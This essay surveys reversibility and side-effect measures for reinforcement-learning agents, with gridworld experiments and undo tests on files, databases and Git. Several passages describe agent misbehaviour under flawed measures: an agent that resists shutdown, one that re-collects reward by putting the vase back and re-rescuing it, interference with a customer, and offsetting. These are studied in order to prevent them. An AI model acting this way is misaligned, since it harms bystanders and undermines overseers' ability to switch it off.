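In an appendix, Grinsztajn and colleagues compare three definitions of reversibility for an agent that takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy:

- *Discounted visits*: Σ_k g^k · P(the agent is in s after k steps)
- *Fixed time step*: the largest value, over all k, of P(the agent is in s after k steps)
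- *First return*: Σ_k P(the agent is in s for the first time after k steps)

Each of the three measures has a version that covers only the first K steps. The paper uses first return, the probability of ever coming back. It has no discount factor to set, as discounted visits does, and it counts a return at any time rather than only at a fixed time step.

Three cases show how much the choice matters. In the first, the agent visits s exactly once, after two or three steps with equal probability. In the second, it has a 50% chance of returning after two steps and staying, and otherwise never returns. In the third, it always returns after two steps and stays. The last column gives the discounted reachability of s from the state right after the action, and g is 0.99 throughout.

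| What happens after the action | Discounted visits | Fixed time step | First return | Discounted reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain return, then leaves for good | 0.98 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.985 |
| Even chance of return, then stays | 49.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| Certain return, then stays | 98.0 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |

Discounted visits count every step the agent spends in s, so the result can be far above 1. In the table, a 50% chance of a lasting return scores fifty times as much as a certain return that doesn't last. The score doesn't measure whether the agent can get back, but it may be useful when the point of returning is to stay, as with a robot that has to remain at its charging station.

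The fixed time step gives the first two cases the same score. An agent that is certain to come back to s scores only 0.5 because nobody can predict at which step it will be there. If the agent can wait in s after it arrives, this problem disappears, because the probability of being there only grows over time.

Discounted reachability counts only the first arrival, as first return does, and gives it less weight the later it comes, as discounted visits do.

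### What the way back costs

The number of steps is a poor measure of effort if some steps carry much larger penalties than others. Krakovna and colleagues point out that discounted reachability ignores these penalties. If an agent can restore a state in one step, but only with an action that brings a large negative reward, the reachability is still g, the same as if the action carried no penalty. They suggest adding a term for these penalties but leave it to later work.

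*On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (2021) ranks the probability of reaching the target above cost. The agent considers only the policies that reach the target with the highest possible probability, and looks among them for the one with the lowest expected cost. Under this rule, the certain way back from the attic is better than the risky one from the shelf at any discount factor. However, even a tiny difference in probability outweighs any difference in cost, so a certain return that costs a million points is better than one that costs almost nothing but fails once in a billion attempts.

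Sometimes no policy is best under such a rule. Suppose waiting has no penalty and the only way home has a penalty of 10 points, discounted for delay. Going home one step later always makes the discounted penalty slightly smaller, so for every policy that goes home, there is a better one that also does. An agent that waits forever avoids the penalty but never gets home.

Canonaco and colleagues give each action a cost and work out two budgets for undoing it. Their models contain no probabilities, so they can't compute an expected cost.

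Each possible outcome has a lowest-cost way back, and the *best-case* budget is the highest of these costs. The *worst-case* budget is the highest cost the agent could face while following a policy that guarantees the return. If that policy contains a loop that the agent may have to repeat any number of times, the worst-case budget is unbounded. The best-case budget applies to weak reversibility and the worst-case budget to strong reversibility.

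Their shopping agent shows the difference. Every action costs 1 except returning an item that has already shipped, which costs 10. When the agent tries to add an item to the cart, it may succeed, or the item may become unavailable. The agent can undo either outcome with one action, by removing the item or searching for a new candidate, so adding to the cart has a worst-case budget of 1.

Undoing an order is harder, because the agent has to have the item in its cart again to return to the state before the order.

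| State of the order | Cheapest way back | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet shipped | cancel, search, add to cart | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| Shipped | return the item, search, add to cart | 10 + 1 + 1 = 12 |

The best-case budget is 12, the larger of the two. There is no worst-case bound, because adding to the cart may fail any number of times, and the agent has to search and try again after each failure. The return is still guaranteed under the earlier fairness assumption, so the order would count as strongly reversible under a test that ignores cost.

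The loop comes entirely from putting the item back in the cart. A customer who only wants to get rid of the order doesn't need that step, so their worst case is the 10 points for returning the item. An agent that asks for approval whenever there is no worst-case bound would ask about this order for a reason that has little to do with the customer's money.

Risks can also differ greatly even when the worst case is unbounded. Suppose each attempt to add the item costs 2, including the search, and succeeds with probability q. The expected cost of undoing a shipped order is then 10 + 2/q.

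| | q = 0.9 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-case budget | 12 | 12 |
| Worst-case budget | unbounded | unbounded |
| Expected cost | 12.2 | 210 |
| Probability of getting back for at most 12 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Probability of getting back for at most 16 | 0.999 | 0.03 |

Each budget is the same in both columns, although one order is easy to undo and the other is not. If the probabilities are known, the chance of getting back within a given budget is more informative. This is the K-step measure with costs in place of steps, and a designer can calculate it for several budgets instead of choosing one.

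Canonaco and colleagues applied their method to the same 1,871 benchmark actions discussed earlier. For 693 of them, a larger budget can't guarantee a way back with a single policy, because the action overwrites something regardless of what was there before. Of the 900 actions for which they found some way back, 383 have a finite worst-case budget, which is never more than 2 when every action costs 1.

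Another 506 actions rely on unlimited retries, so they have no worst-case bound. Unbounded recovery is rare outside Zenotravel, an air travel benchmark that accounts for 504 of these actions. Without it, 383 of the remaining 396 actions have a finite bound. The unbounded cases may also partly reflect the search method, which uses only the variables in the action's own preconditions. A wider search might find a lower-cost way back, or one without a loop.

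The budgets also depend heavily on how the researchers set the costs. They tried a cost of 1 for every action, then a higher cost for actions that involve more variables, then a further charge for actions with more possible outcomes. The classification of the actions stayed the same, but the mean best-case budget rose from 4.5 to 17.2 and then 19.6. The choice of costs matters even more when the spending limit is fixed. The researchers' quick test rejects an action if even a low estimate of the cost of undoing it is above the limit. With a limit of 10, it rejected 64 of 1,178 actions under the first system, 656 under the second and 704 under the third.

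None of these costs came from a real application. Canonaco and colleagues write that in practice the costs should reflect time, resources, risk or the user's effort. A limit of 10 is meaningful only once someone has decided how many points to assign to, for example, an hour on the phone to customer service.

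## What the current state is compared with

Unreachability and relative reachability both compare the current state with another state. In earlier examples this was mostly the starting state, and in a few it was the state before the last action or the state that would have resulted from doing nothing. Choosing the comparison state is fairly easy in a static environment, where nothing changes unless the agent acts. Restaurants, roads and shared files also change without the agent, and there the choice can determine whether the agent interferes with other people.

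### Why the start stops working

In the sushi restaurant described earlier, a belt carries a dish towards a customer, who eats it. Nobody can then bring the dish back. If the current state is compared with the starting state, this loss counts against the agent just as if it had thrown the dish in the bin.

This effect can be calculated in a model with two states, uneaten and eaten. While the dish is uneaten, the agent can reach both states. Once it is eaten, the agent can reach only the eaten state. Relative reachability is therefore 1/2 if the customer eats the dish and 0 if the agent takes it off the belt first. With β = 2 and ten steps left, the agent receives a penalty of 10 points if the customer eats. Each extra step loses the agent one point, so it would walk up to nine extra steps to take the dish away from the customer.

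The general problem, as Krakovna describes it, is that an agent required to keep its starting state reachable has a reason to prevent every irreversible event around it, including people eating. This is called *interference*, which means departing from the default course of events for some purpose other than the task.

### Two ways of doing nothing

The remedy is to compare the current state with the state that would have occurred anyway, which can be done in two ways. Let s₀ be the starting state and sₜ the state after t steps.

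- *The start*: the comparison state is always s₀.
- *Inaction since the start*: the comparison state is the one the environment would be in after t steps if the agent had done nothing since s₀.
- *Inaction at the last step*: the comparison state is the one that would have followed sₜ₋₁ if the agent had done nothing just once, instead of its last action.

In a static environment, inaction since the start gives the start itself, and inaction at the last step gives the state before the last action. Otherwise all three can differ. Suppose a belt would drop a vase at step 6, and the agent lifts the vase off at step 3. At step 10 the comparison states are:

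| Comparison state | Where the vase is |
|---|---|
| The start | whole, at the beginning of the belt |
| Inaction since the start | broken, on the floor |
| Inaction at the last step | whole, where the agent put it |

The starting state is the easiest to compare with, because the agent only has to remember it. Comparing with inaction since the start requires simulating a history that never happened, which differs more from the real one the longer the agent works. On the AXRP podcast, Krakovna said this comparison hardly seems relevant for an agent that acts continuously. Comparing with inaction at the last step only requires predicting what would happen if the agent did nothing for one step.

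A baseline of inaction since the start also depends on how many steps have passed, so the current state alone doesn't determine the penalty. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, a post by Krakovna (published as Vika, 2020), suggests two ways around this. The designer can pick one state at random from the history that would result if the agent did nothing, and use it as the comparison throughout. Or the designer can compute a single penalty at the start by comparing the agent's whole planned run with the run in which it does nothing.

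Both kinds of inaction depend on "doing nothing" having a definite meaning. In a gridworld, it is one of the available actions. In a house or an office, it might mean standing still, switching off, or never having been there, which have different consequences.

### A test for interference

In their paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues define a test for interference. The test removes the task reward, leaving only the measure's own rewards or penalties. If some policy then does better than the default policy, such as doing nothing, the measure gives the agent an incentive to interfere.

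They apply the test to a model with two states. By default the agent moves from the first state to the second and can't return, but it can choose to stay in the first. The possible future tasks are to reach one state or the other. Under the future-task reward without a comparison state, staying is better unless the task of reaching the second state is much more likely than the task of reaching the first. At a discount factor of 0.99, it would have to be at least a hundred times as likely.

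Relative reachability passes the test with either kind of inaction if the environment is deterministic. The penalty is never negative. If the agent does nothing, its current state is always the comparison state, so the penalty is 0 at every step, and no other policy can have a lower total penalty. The same argument works for unreachability.

The argument fails when events are random. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a person who walks into the room and, 10% of the time, knocks over a vase. If a program simulates the idle history separately from the real one, the probability that the vase is broken in reality but whole in the simulation is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. In those cases, an agent that did nothing would get a penalty. It could avoid the penalty by keeping the person out of the room, so it again has an incentive to interfere.

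The comparison should instead use the same chance events in both histories, so the person knocks over the vase in both or in neither. In a simulation, the designer can do this by fixing the random seed, the number that determines the simulated chance events. Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to do it outside a simulation, where nobody can look up whether the person would have stumbled.

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pointed out another gap to Krakovna. The test covers only the best policy when there is no task. An agent with a task has to act, and the test doesn't rank a route to the goal that avoids disturbing the sushi above one that disturbs it. Krakovna agreed and said the definition was not the final answer.

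### Offsetting

Comparing with inaction since the start creates a different problem when the agent's job is to change what would have happened. Suppose the agent gets 50 points for lifting the vase off the belt. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so rescuing it makes the current state differ from the comparison state.

Without discounting, an agent that has saved the vase gets no penalty when its state is compared with one in which the vase is broken. It could still reach that state by putting the vase back on the belt, so unreachability is 0. With discounting, unreachability grows with the number of steps needed to reach that state. If breaking the vase would take four steps, unreachability is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 0.04. With β = 2 and ten steps left, an agent that leaves the vase in safety gets a total penalty of about 0.79 points. An agent that puts it back on the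 belt gets a penalty of about 0.12 points before the vase breaks and none afterward. Both have already collected their 50 points, so the agent that destroys the vase ends with the higher score.

Changing β doesn't help if movement is free. A smaller β reduces the gain from breaking the vase but never turns it into a loss, and if β is large enough, the 50 points no longer justify the rescue.

*Offsetting* is when an agent undoes the effects of its own earlier actions. The agent has no incentive to do this if the current state is compared with the state that inaction at the last step would have produced. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, so the comparison state has an unbroken vase.

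### The gridworld experiments

In 2019, Krakovna and colleagues tried both measures with all three comparison states. Their agent learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values for each action in each state and updates them as the agent plays. It trained for 10,000 episodes, or complete runs, with each of 20 random seeds. They used a discount factor of 0.99 or 1 (undiscounted) for reachability and tuned β for every combination, as described earlier.

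Krakovna and colleagues built two environments, Sushi and Vase, to elicit interference and offsetting. In both, a belt carries an object one square to the right after every action, and the agent can take the object off the belt by stepping into the object's square. The object in Sushi is a dish, which the agent has no reason to take. In Vase it is a vase, and the agent's task is to save it. Box is the puzzle described earlier, where the agent can push a box into a corner or to the right. The table shows what the agents did when the penalty counted only losses.

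| Environment and measure | Compared with the start | Inaction since the start | Inaction at the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi, unreachability | leaves the sushi | leaves the sushi | leaves the sushi |
| Sushi, relative reachability | takes the sushi | leaves the sushi | leaves the sushi |
| Vase, either measure, discounted | saves the vase | saves it, then puts it back | saves the vase |
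| Vase, either measure, undiscounted | saves the vase | saves the vase | saves the vase |
| Box, unreachability | corner | corner | corner |
| Box, relative reachability | to the right | to the right | to the right |

The first row is misleading. An agent that compares the current state with the starting state should have a reason to take the sushi, and with relative reachability it did. With unreachability it didn't, but only because the penalty was at its maximum whatever the agent did. The belt moves at every step, so even an agent that rescued the dish could never return to the starting state, with the dish at the beginning of the belt and itself in its old position. A constant penalty only encourages the agent to finish sooner. On AXRP, Krakovna called the result an artifact of the gridworld. If the agent could have carried the dish back to where it began, unreachability would have given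 it the same reason to interfere.

In an earlier version of the experiment, from 2018, the result was the opposite, and the agent penalized for making the start unreachable did take the sushi off the belt. But that version had no goal to reach, so under a constant penalty every behaviour scored the same. Krakovna and colleagues later added a goal because the agents had trouble settling on a policy without one.

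The experiments on future tasks used Sushi again, with 50,000 episodes of training. Krakovna and colleagues counted how often the agent interfered per episode:

| Extra reward | Interference per episode |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 |
| For future tasks, no comparison state | 1 |
| For future tasks, compared with inaction since the start | 0 |

The second row is zero for the same reason as before. When the future-task reward was estimated by a small neural network instead of calculated exactly, adding the comparison with inaction reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 per episode.

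In Vase, both discounted measures led the agent to offset when the comparison state was inaction since the start, but not with either of the other two comparison states. The undiscounted measures gave no incentive to offset except in the case described earlier, where the penalty counted gains as well as losses.

In Box, the choice of comparison state made no difference. On a scale where 0 is the unwanted behaviour and 1 is the wanted one, unreachability scored 0 and relative reachability scored close to 1 with all three comparison states. In the 2018 version, pushing the box into the corner earned 45 points and taking the longer path, which pushes it to the right, earned 43, so a penalty difference of just over 2 points would have been enough to make the agent prefer the longer path. Relative reachability led to the longer path for every β between 0.05 and 2, so that result didn't depend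 on a careful choice of β.

The 2018 experiments also included a penalty that ignored reachability and added up the distances of the agent and the object from their positions in the comparison state. When the comparison state was the one that would have resulted from inaction since the start, this penalty also made the agent save the vase and put it back. Such a penalty counts saving a vase and breaking one as equal departures from the comparison state, while undiscounted unreachability counts only breaking it as a loss. A better measure can therefore remove some of the bad incentives that a comparison state creates.

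In the off-switch environment described earlier, the outcome depends on the comparison state as well as on whether gains count. In a comment on Vika's post, the researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, rejected comparing each outcome with the agent's present state. An agent that is now switched on would lose a great deal by allowing a shutdown, so it would have a strong reason to prevent it.

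### Effects that come later

When the 2019 experiments appeared, inaction at the last step looked like the best choice because it avoided both interference and offsetting. But it handles slow consequences poorly. In Vika's example, an agent drops a vase from a tall building. By the time the vase hits the ground, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at the last step.

This example is less of a problem for a measure based on reachability. If the agent has no way to catch the vase, a whole vase is already unreachable while the vase is in the air, so the penalty comes at once. The measure misses consequences that the agent could still prevent but won't. Suppose the agent puts a vase on a moving belt. It could take the vase off again, so it has lost nothing yet. At each later step, the belt carries the vase onwards, just as it would if the agent did nothing. When the vase breaks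 at the final step, it also breaks in the comparison state, so the agent never incurs an undiscounted penalty for destroying it.

*Inaction rollouts* address this. After each action, a program simulates two futures in which the agent does nothing more, one starting from the current state and the other from the comparison state. In the first, the vase rides to the end of the belt and breaks. In the second, it stays where it was. The penalty reflects this difference, so it comes when the agent puts the vase on the belt.

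But rollouts don't give the agent a reason to prevent harm it has already set in motion. In the paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that has to go to the shop. It opens the front door, and unless somebody closes the door, the wind will knock over a vase in the hall. The vase breaks in the rollout from the open door but not in the rollout from the closed door, so the agent gets a penalty for opening the door.

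Next, the agent can close the door or walk away. If it walks away, it gets no further penalty, because doing nothing would also have left the door open. Closing the door would use up a step and wouldn't cancel the first penalty. So the agent leaves the door open, and the vase breaks. If the current state is instead compared with the state that would have resulted from doing nothing since the start, in which the vase is whole, the agent avoids a penalty by closing the door.

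Vika gives a version with higher stakes. An agent accelerates a car towards its destination, and the car then keeps its speed by default. Further along the road, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. The agent gets a penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. After that, running the light is the default, so the agent has no reason to stop.

Rollouts can also predict harm that would never happen. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* gives the example of an agent that jumps. In the rollout, the agent does nothing more once it is in the air, so the simulated jump has no landing. The paper suggests simulating the agent's own policy instead, which would include the landing. In the shopping example, the simulation would also include closing the door, if the agent planned to close it.

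### When undoing one's own work is right

Closing the door is also offsetting, since the agent undoes its own earlier action. This is right because the open door was not the aim of the trip, whereas putting the vase back on the belt is wrong because the aim of the rescue was to keep the vase whole. Neither inaction baseline separates the two cases, because comparing the current state with inaction at the last step gives the agent no incentive to offset in either case, and comparing it with inaction since the start can give an incentive in both.

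For this reason Krakovna switched from recommending a comparison with inaction at the last step to recommending one with inaction since the start, and relied on the task reward to rule out the bad kind of offsetting. In Vase, the agent got 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. If it instead got one point for every step on which the vase was whole, breaking the vase would lose it one point per step and, in the example above, reduce its penalty by less than 0.1 points. Krakovna said on AXRP that in the first version of the environment, the agent collected the original reward repeatedly by putting the vase back on the belt and taking it off again. A change to the layout stopped this by preventing the agent from catching up with a vase it had put back.

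The paper on impact regularizers raises three objections to this solution. A reward large enough to protect the finished task may also outweigh the penalty for any harm that comes with the task. Many tasks have no finished state, because the agent earns its reward bit by bit. An agent that keeps earning reward after the task is complete has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off.

Filan objected on AXRP that a comparison with the idle history counts the consequences of success as the agent's impact. If an agent finds a cure for cancer, these include people living longer and doing things they otherwise wouldn't have done. If it builds a power plant, it should keep the electricity but clean up the pollution. To specify in advance which consequences are welcome, the designer would have to list most of what the task is for.

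As a compromise, Krakovna suggests restarting the idle history each time the agent receives a reward. After the rescue, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so the agent has nothing to offset. On the way to the shop, the agent hasn't yet earned a reward, so the comparison state still has the door closed. This works only if rewards are rare and mark real achievements, and Krakovna later called the idea somewhat ad hoc. The paper on impact regularizers proposes using a diagram of causes and effects, so that the agent would leave alone whatever follows from reaching the goal and could undo the rest. That would handle the vase and the door correctly, but somebody has to supply the diagram, and the paper leaves open how to extend the method to tasks without a goal state.

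### When doing nothing causes a crash

Comparing with inaction also assumes that doing nothing is a reasonable default. On a winding road, a car whose driver does nothing crashes within seconds. If the current state is compared with what would have followed from doing nothing at the last step, the comparison is therefore always with a wreck. An agent that spills coffee over the seats or scrapes a door has lost nothing by comparison, because the crash would have done the same damage.

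Krakovna and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They reply that a better default would be a policy that follows the road safely, in which case spilled coffee would count. They concede that such a default depends on the task, so a designer would need a new one for each job, which makes a general measure much less appealing. Krakovna's 2019 slides on the Future of Life Institute website still list the winding road as an open question.

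Comparing with inaction since the start works better if the trip begins in a garage, because the idle car would stay there and the coffee would stay in its cup. It doesn't help if the agent takes over from a human driver on the motorway. The paper on impact regularizers uses that case to argue that the comparison state should come from a safe policy, and that finding such a policy for tasks that need constant control is an unsolved problem.

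Krakovna disagrees about what the comparison state is for. In the paper on future tasks, it represents what happens by default, and its purpose is to filter out events the agent didn't cause, not to model good behaviour. This is convincing for the sushi, which the customer would have eaten whether or not the agent existed. It is less convincing for the car, which would crash only because the agent is driving. In the comments on Krakovna's post, Turner suggested that designers could train a simple, less capable policy and use it as the default at each step. A simple driving policy would keep the car on the road, so the comparison state would no longer be a wreck.

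Even a harmless default can be a poor basis for comparison where small causes have large effects. An agent that walks across a room disturbs the air, and the weather weeks later may differ from what it would have been if the agent had stood still. The paper on impact regularizers points out that every action then looks like a large change, so the agent either does nothing or needs a penalty too small to prevent real damage. It discusses a proposal to compare probabilities instead of single histories, since a walk across the room hardly changes the chance of a storm even if it changes which days are stormy.

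### Going back after someone else has been at work

These problems also arise outside gridworlds. Software agents edit files that people edit too, and the usual remedy for a mistake is to restore an earlier version. In November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi tested what such remedies do when someone else has made a change in the meantime.

In the file tests, a program saved a copy of a text file, an agent's edit changed the file, and in some cases a later edit by someone else followed. Waghmare and Sufi then tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit. The first put back the whole saved copy. The second did so only if nobody had touched the file since the agent. The third, a three-way merge, used the saved copy to work out which changes were the agent's and removed only those. Each result was the same for all four test files:

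| Later edit by someone else | Put back the saved copy | Put back only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | original restored | original restored | original restored |
| In another paragraph | later edit erased | nothing restored | agent's edit removed, later edit kept |
| On the same line | later edit erased | nothing restored | nothing restored |

The simplest form of undo erases a colleague's work whenever there is any, as it did in all four files. These files differed only in their characters and line endings, so the result doesn't mean that work is lost every time in real offices.

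Waghmare and Sufi ran similar tests on a database and on Git, which programmers use to record versions of their files. They tried each case on two small examples and checked separately whether the result matched the starting state and whether later work survived.

| What the recovery did | Matched the start | Kept later work |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted a new table that nobody had used | 2 of 2 | no later work |
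| Deleted a new table with automatic row numbers | 0 of 2 | no later work |
| Deleted a new table after someone had added a row | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Reversed a change to one row after someone had edited another row | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Undid the latest Git commit after a colleague had added one | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

A match with the starting state is a poor sign of a good recovery. In the second row, the only difference from the start was an empty internal table that the database had created to count rows, which few users would notice. The third row is the deleted table mentioned near the beginning, where the database matched the start exactly but somebody lost their data. In the fourth, the recovery did what it should, but the database didn't match the start because the other person's edit was still there.

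The Git case failed in both respects. The command moved back one commit (a recorded set of changes) on the assumption that the latest was the agent's. It removed the colleague's commit from the current version history and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file remained on disk. Checking that the latest commit was still the agent's prevented this in both examples, but it also meant nothing was undone.

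Even when no colleague is involved, undoing an action may not fully restore the earlier state. When the agent made a commit partway through merging two versions, undoing the commit restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was under way. Comparing only the files would have missed that loss.

The three comparison states explain what goes wrong with the saved copy. Suppose the agent has made a mistaken edit, and a colleague has since edited another paragraph. The agent can restore the saved copy, merge, or reapply its own edit in one step each, but it can't recreate the colleague's words once they are gone. At a discount factor of 0.99, the unreachability of each comparison state is:

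| What the agent does next | Edits left in the file | Start | Inaction since the start | Inaction at the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | both | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Puts back the saved copy | neither | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Merges | colleague's only | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

If the current state is compared with the starting state, the agent gets the lowest penalty by erasing the colleague's work. This is interference, as in the sushi restaurant, though here it looks like tidying up. If the comparison is with inaction at the last step, the colleague's edit is safe, but the agent gets the lowest penalty by leaving its own mistake in the file, just as it leaves the front door open. Only a comparison with inaction since the start gives the merge the lowest penalty, because the file would contain the colleague's edit and not the agent's if the agent had never touched it.

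That reasoning assumes the colleague would have written the same words even without the agent's edit, which is plausible for a separate paragraph. If both edits are on the same line, the colleague may have been correcting the agent's sentence, and the file doesn't show what they would have written otherwise. In all four files in Waghmare and Sufi's tests, the merge stopped at this point and left the agent's mistake in place for a person to fix.

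## Which lost states should count

The comparison state determines which losses count against the agent, but not how much each one counts. Relative reachability weights every state in the model equally, so losing a state in which a speck of dust lies elsewhere counts as much as losing one in which a person is alive.

Suppose a model records whether a person is alive and where a speck of dust is. The speck can be in any of 999 places in a room or outside the window, and the agent can move it around the room but can't get it back from outside. The model has 2 × 1,000 = 2,000 states, and the agent can reach all of them at the start. If the person dies, the agent loses the 1,000 states in which the person is alive, and relative reachability is 1/2. If the speck blows out of the window, the agent loses 1,998 states, and relative reachability is 0.999. The penalty for losing the speck is almost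 twice the penalty for the person's death.

### A weight for each state

Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding a weight wₛ for each state, because people care much more about being able to reach some states than others:

weighted loss = Σₛ wₛ · max(R(b;s) − R(x;s), 0)

If every weight is 1/|S|, this is relative reachability. If the comparison state b has weight 1 and every other state has weight 0, the only remaining term is the unreachability of b. The return-to-start definition is therefore the reachable-set definition with all the weight on b.

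The two vases illustrate the effect of other weights. The first is the museum piece, and the second is the one that came free with the flowers. The comparison state is state 1, in which both vases are intact. The table gives the undiscounted loss.

| Weights | Break the free vase | Break the museum piece | Break both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, 1/4 on each state | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| All on state 1 (both intact) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
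| All on state 3 (only the museum piece intact) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Half on state 1, half on state 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

In the third row, the start has a weight of 0, so breaking the free vase counts as no loss, even though the agent can never return to the start.

In the fourth row, breaking the free vase brings a loss of 1/2, even though that row looks like the natural choice for an owner who cares only about the museum piece and so is equally happy in states 1 and 3. The sum includes the loss of state 1 even though state 3 would do just as well. To express indifference between the two, the designer has to give the starting state no weight, although nothing is wrong with it.

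The speck of dust causes the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose each state with the person alive weighs 999 times as much as each state with the person dead, and the weights add up to 1. The person's death now loses 0.999 of the total weight, but so does the loss of the speck, because it removes 999 of the 1,000 states in which the person is alive. Raising the weight on life further doesn't reduce the penalty for losing the speck.

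One remedy is to weight groups of states. On AXRP, Krakovna said that a measure can be based on whether the agent can reach a set of states instead of a single one. If the set contains every state in which the person is alive, wherever the dust is, the loss is 1 when the person dies and 0 when a speck of dust blows away. Defining such a set requires someone to decide which differences between states to ignore.

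### Close enough to the target

Krakovna and colleagues also propose a softer version, in which an agent gets partial credit for reaching a state close to the target. They designed it for large models, where an agent often can't reach the exact state but can reach one much like it. It needs a distance δ between states. If xₜ is the agent's state after t steps, *similarity-based reachability* is

undiscounted: max_π lim E[exp(−δ(xₜ,s))] as t grows

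discounted: max_π Σₜ (1 − g)gᵗ E[exp(−δ(xₜ,s))]

The credit is 1 at distance 0 and shrinks towards 0 as the distance grows. Both formulas reduce to ordinary reachability if any two different states are infinitely far apart and the agent can stay in the target once it arrives.

Now suppose an agent breaks a vase and buys a near-identical one. The model has three states: the original vase, the broken vase and the replacement. From the original, the agent can reach all three. From the replacement, it can break the vase and buy another, but it can't get the original back. With the broken vase infinitely far from the other two states, the undiscounted results after the swap are:

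| Distance from original to replacement | Unreachability of the original | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| Infinite (exact match required) | 1 | 0.33 |

If the designer looks only at unreachability and requires states to match exactly, the swap is as irreversible as leaving the pieces on the floor. If the designer instead measures the distance between the original state and the state after the swap, and that distance is small, the swap is almost fully reversible.

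Partial credit could also fix the return-to-start definition in the gridworld with the box, where both pushes had an unreachability of 1. Suppose ending up on the wrong side of the box has a distance of 0.1, and a box stuck in the corner has a distance of 3. Unreachability is then about 0.10 for the push to the right and 0.95 for the push into the corner, so the two pushes could receive different penalties.

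The result depends on δ, which the model does not determine. Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *Reversible changes*, makes this point with the robot that kicks a bucket of water into a pool. If people care only about the amount of water, the robot can refill the bucket from the pool. If they care about the exact balance of salts, undoing the kick takes a lot of work. If they care about the exact molecules, undoing it is impossible. Armstrong argues that almost every action is irreversible in the strict sense, and that people call many of them reversible because they don't care about the difference that remains.

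Returning very close to the original state can also leave a large loss of reachable states. In the comments on Armstrong's post, Donald Hobson imagines that the water is meant for a nuclear reactor, which will explode if the salt content isn't quite right. Water with slightly different salts is very close to the original by any ordinary measure, so the unreachability of the original state is small. But the states in which the reactor runs safely are no longer reachable with a refilled bucket. The upper bound proved earlier relied on going back to b and then on to some other state, and getting close to b doesn't guarantee that the other state can be reached.

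### Weights as the chance of a future task

In their 2020 paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues give a reason to weight some states more than others. Breaking a vase matters, they argue, because somebody may later want the agent to do something with it, such as put flowers in it. Krakovna added on the AXRP podcast that breaking the vase wouldn't matter in a throwaway environment that nobody would use again.

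They therefore model two tasks in a row. The agent knows the first. The second begins in whatever state the first leaves behind, and consists of reaching one goal state s for a reward of 1. F(s) is the probability that s will be the goal. While the agent works on the first task, it receives an extra reward for being well placed to do the second:

r_aux(x) = β · D(x) · Σₛ F(s) · R(x;s)

R is discounted reachability. D(x) is 1 when the first task ends and 1 − g at every earlier step, as if the second task had a 1 − g chance of beginning at each step. The probabilities F(s) replace the weights wₛ. If F(s) is 1 for the starting state, the agent is rewarded for being able to return to the start.

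Krakovna and colleagues give every goal the same probability, 1/|S|. They expect single goal states to cover most of what matters, because an agent that can still do a task with each of two vases can usually do a task that involves both.

Adding a hypothetical *reference agent* avoids rewarding interference. This agent begins the second task from the comparison state b, the state that inaction since the start would have produced. Both agents head for the same goal, and whichever arrives first waits for the other. The real agent earns its reward only when both are there. If the reference agent can't reach the goal, the real agent can't earn the reward, so it gains nothing by keeping that goal within reach.

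In a deterministic model, this reward amounts to a penalty on relative reachability. Suppose the agent needs n steps to reach s and the reference agent needs m. Both are there after max(n, m) steps, and because g is below 1,

g^max(n,m) = min(gⁿ, gᵐ) = min(R(x;s), R(b;s))

For any two numbers a and c,

min(a, c) = c − max(c − a, 0)

If c is the larger, subtracting the gap leaves a. If it isn't, nothing comes off and c remains. Setting a = R(x;s) and c = R(b;s), multiplying by F(s) and adding up over all goals gives

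Σₛ F(s) · min(R(x;s), R(b;s)) = Σₛ F(s) · R(b;s) − Σₛ F(s) · max(R(b;s) − R(x;s), 0)

The last sum is the loss weighted by F. If F is uniform, this loss is relative reachability. The sum before it depends only on b, which the agent can't change at any given step because b comes from a history in which the agent did nothing. Whatever increases the reward therefore reduces the loss by the same amount.

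This holds in the two-vase example. Suppose the first vase is broken and the comparison state has both intact. The agent is already in state 2 but waits one step for the reference agent to get there. It could reach state 4 in one step but waits until the second, when the reference agent arrives. It never reaches states 1 or 3. Its average is therefore (g + g²)/4. An agent still in the comparison state would average (1 + 2g + g²)/4. The difference is (1 + g)/4, which is the relative reachability found earlier.

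Krakovna and colleagues use the same identity and conclude that the two methods produce the same incentives. That is right for a choice between states at a given step, but the methods treat time differently. When relative reachability is applied as a penalty at every step, an agent that has broken a vase incurs about half the total penalty if it finishes in 10 steps instead of 20. In the future-task reward, the discounted factors D add up to 1 however long the task takes, so a loss of a given size reduces the total reward by the same amount and the agent has no such reason to finish sooner.

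If the comparison is with inaction at the last step, the identity still holds, but the agent's earlier actions help determine b, so the sum that depends on b gives the agent a reason to keep as many states reachable as possible, including those with uneaten sushi.

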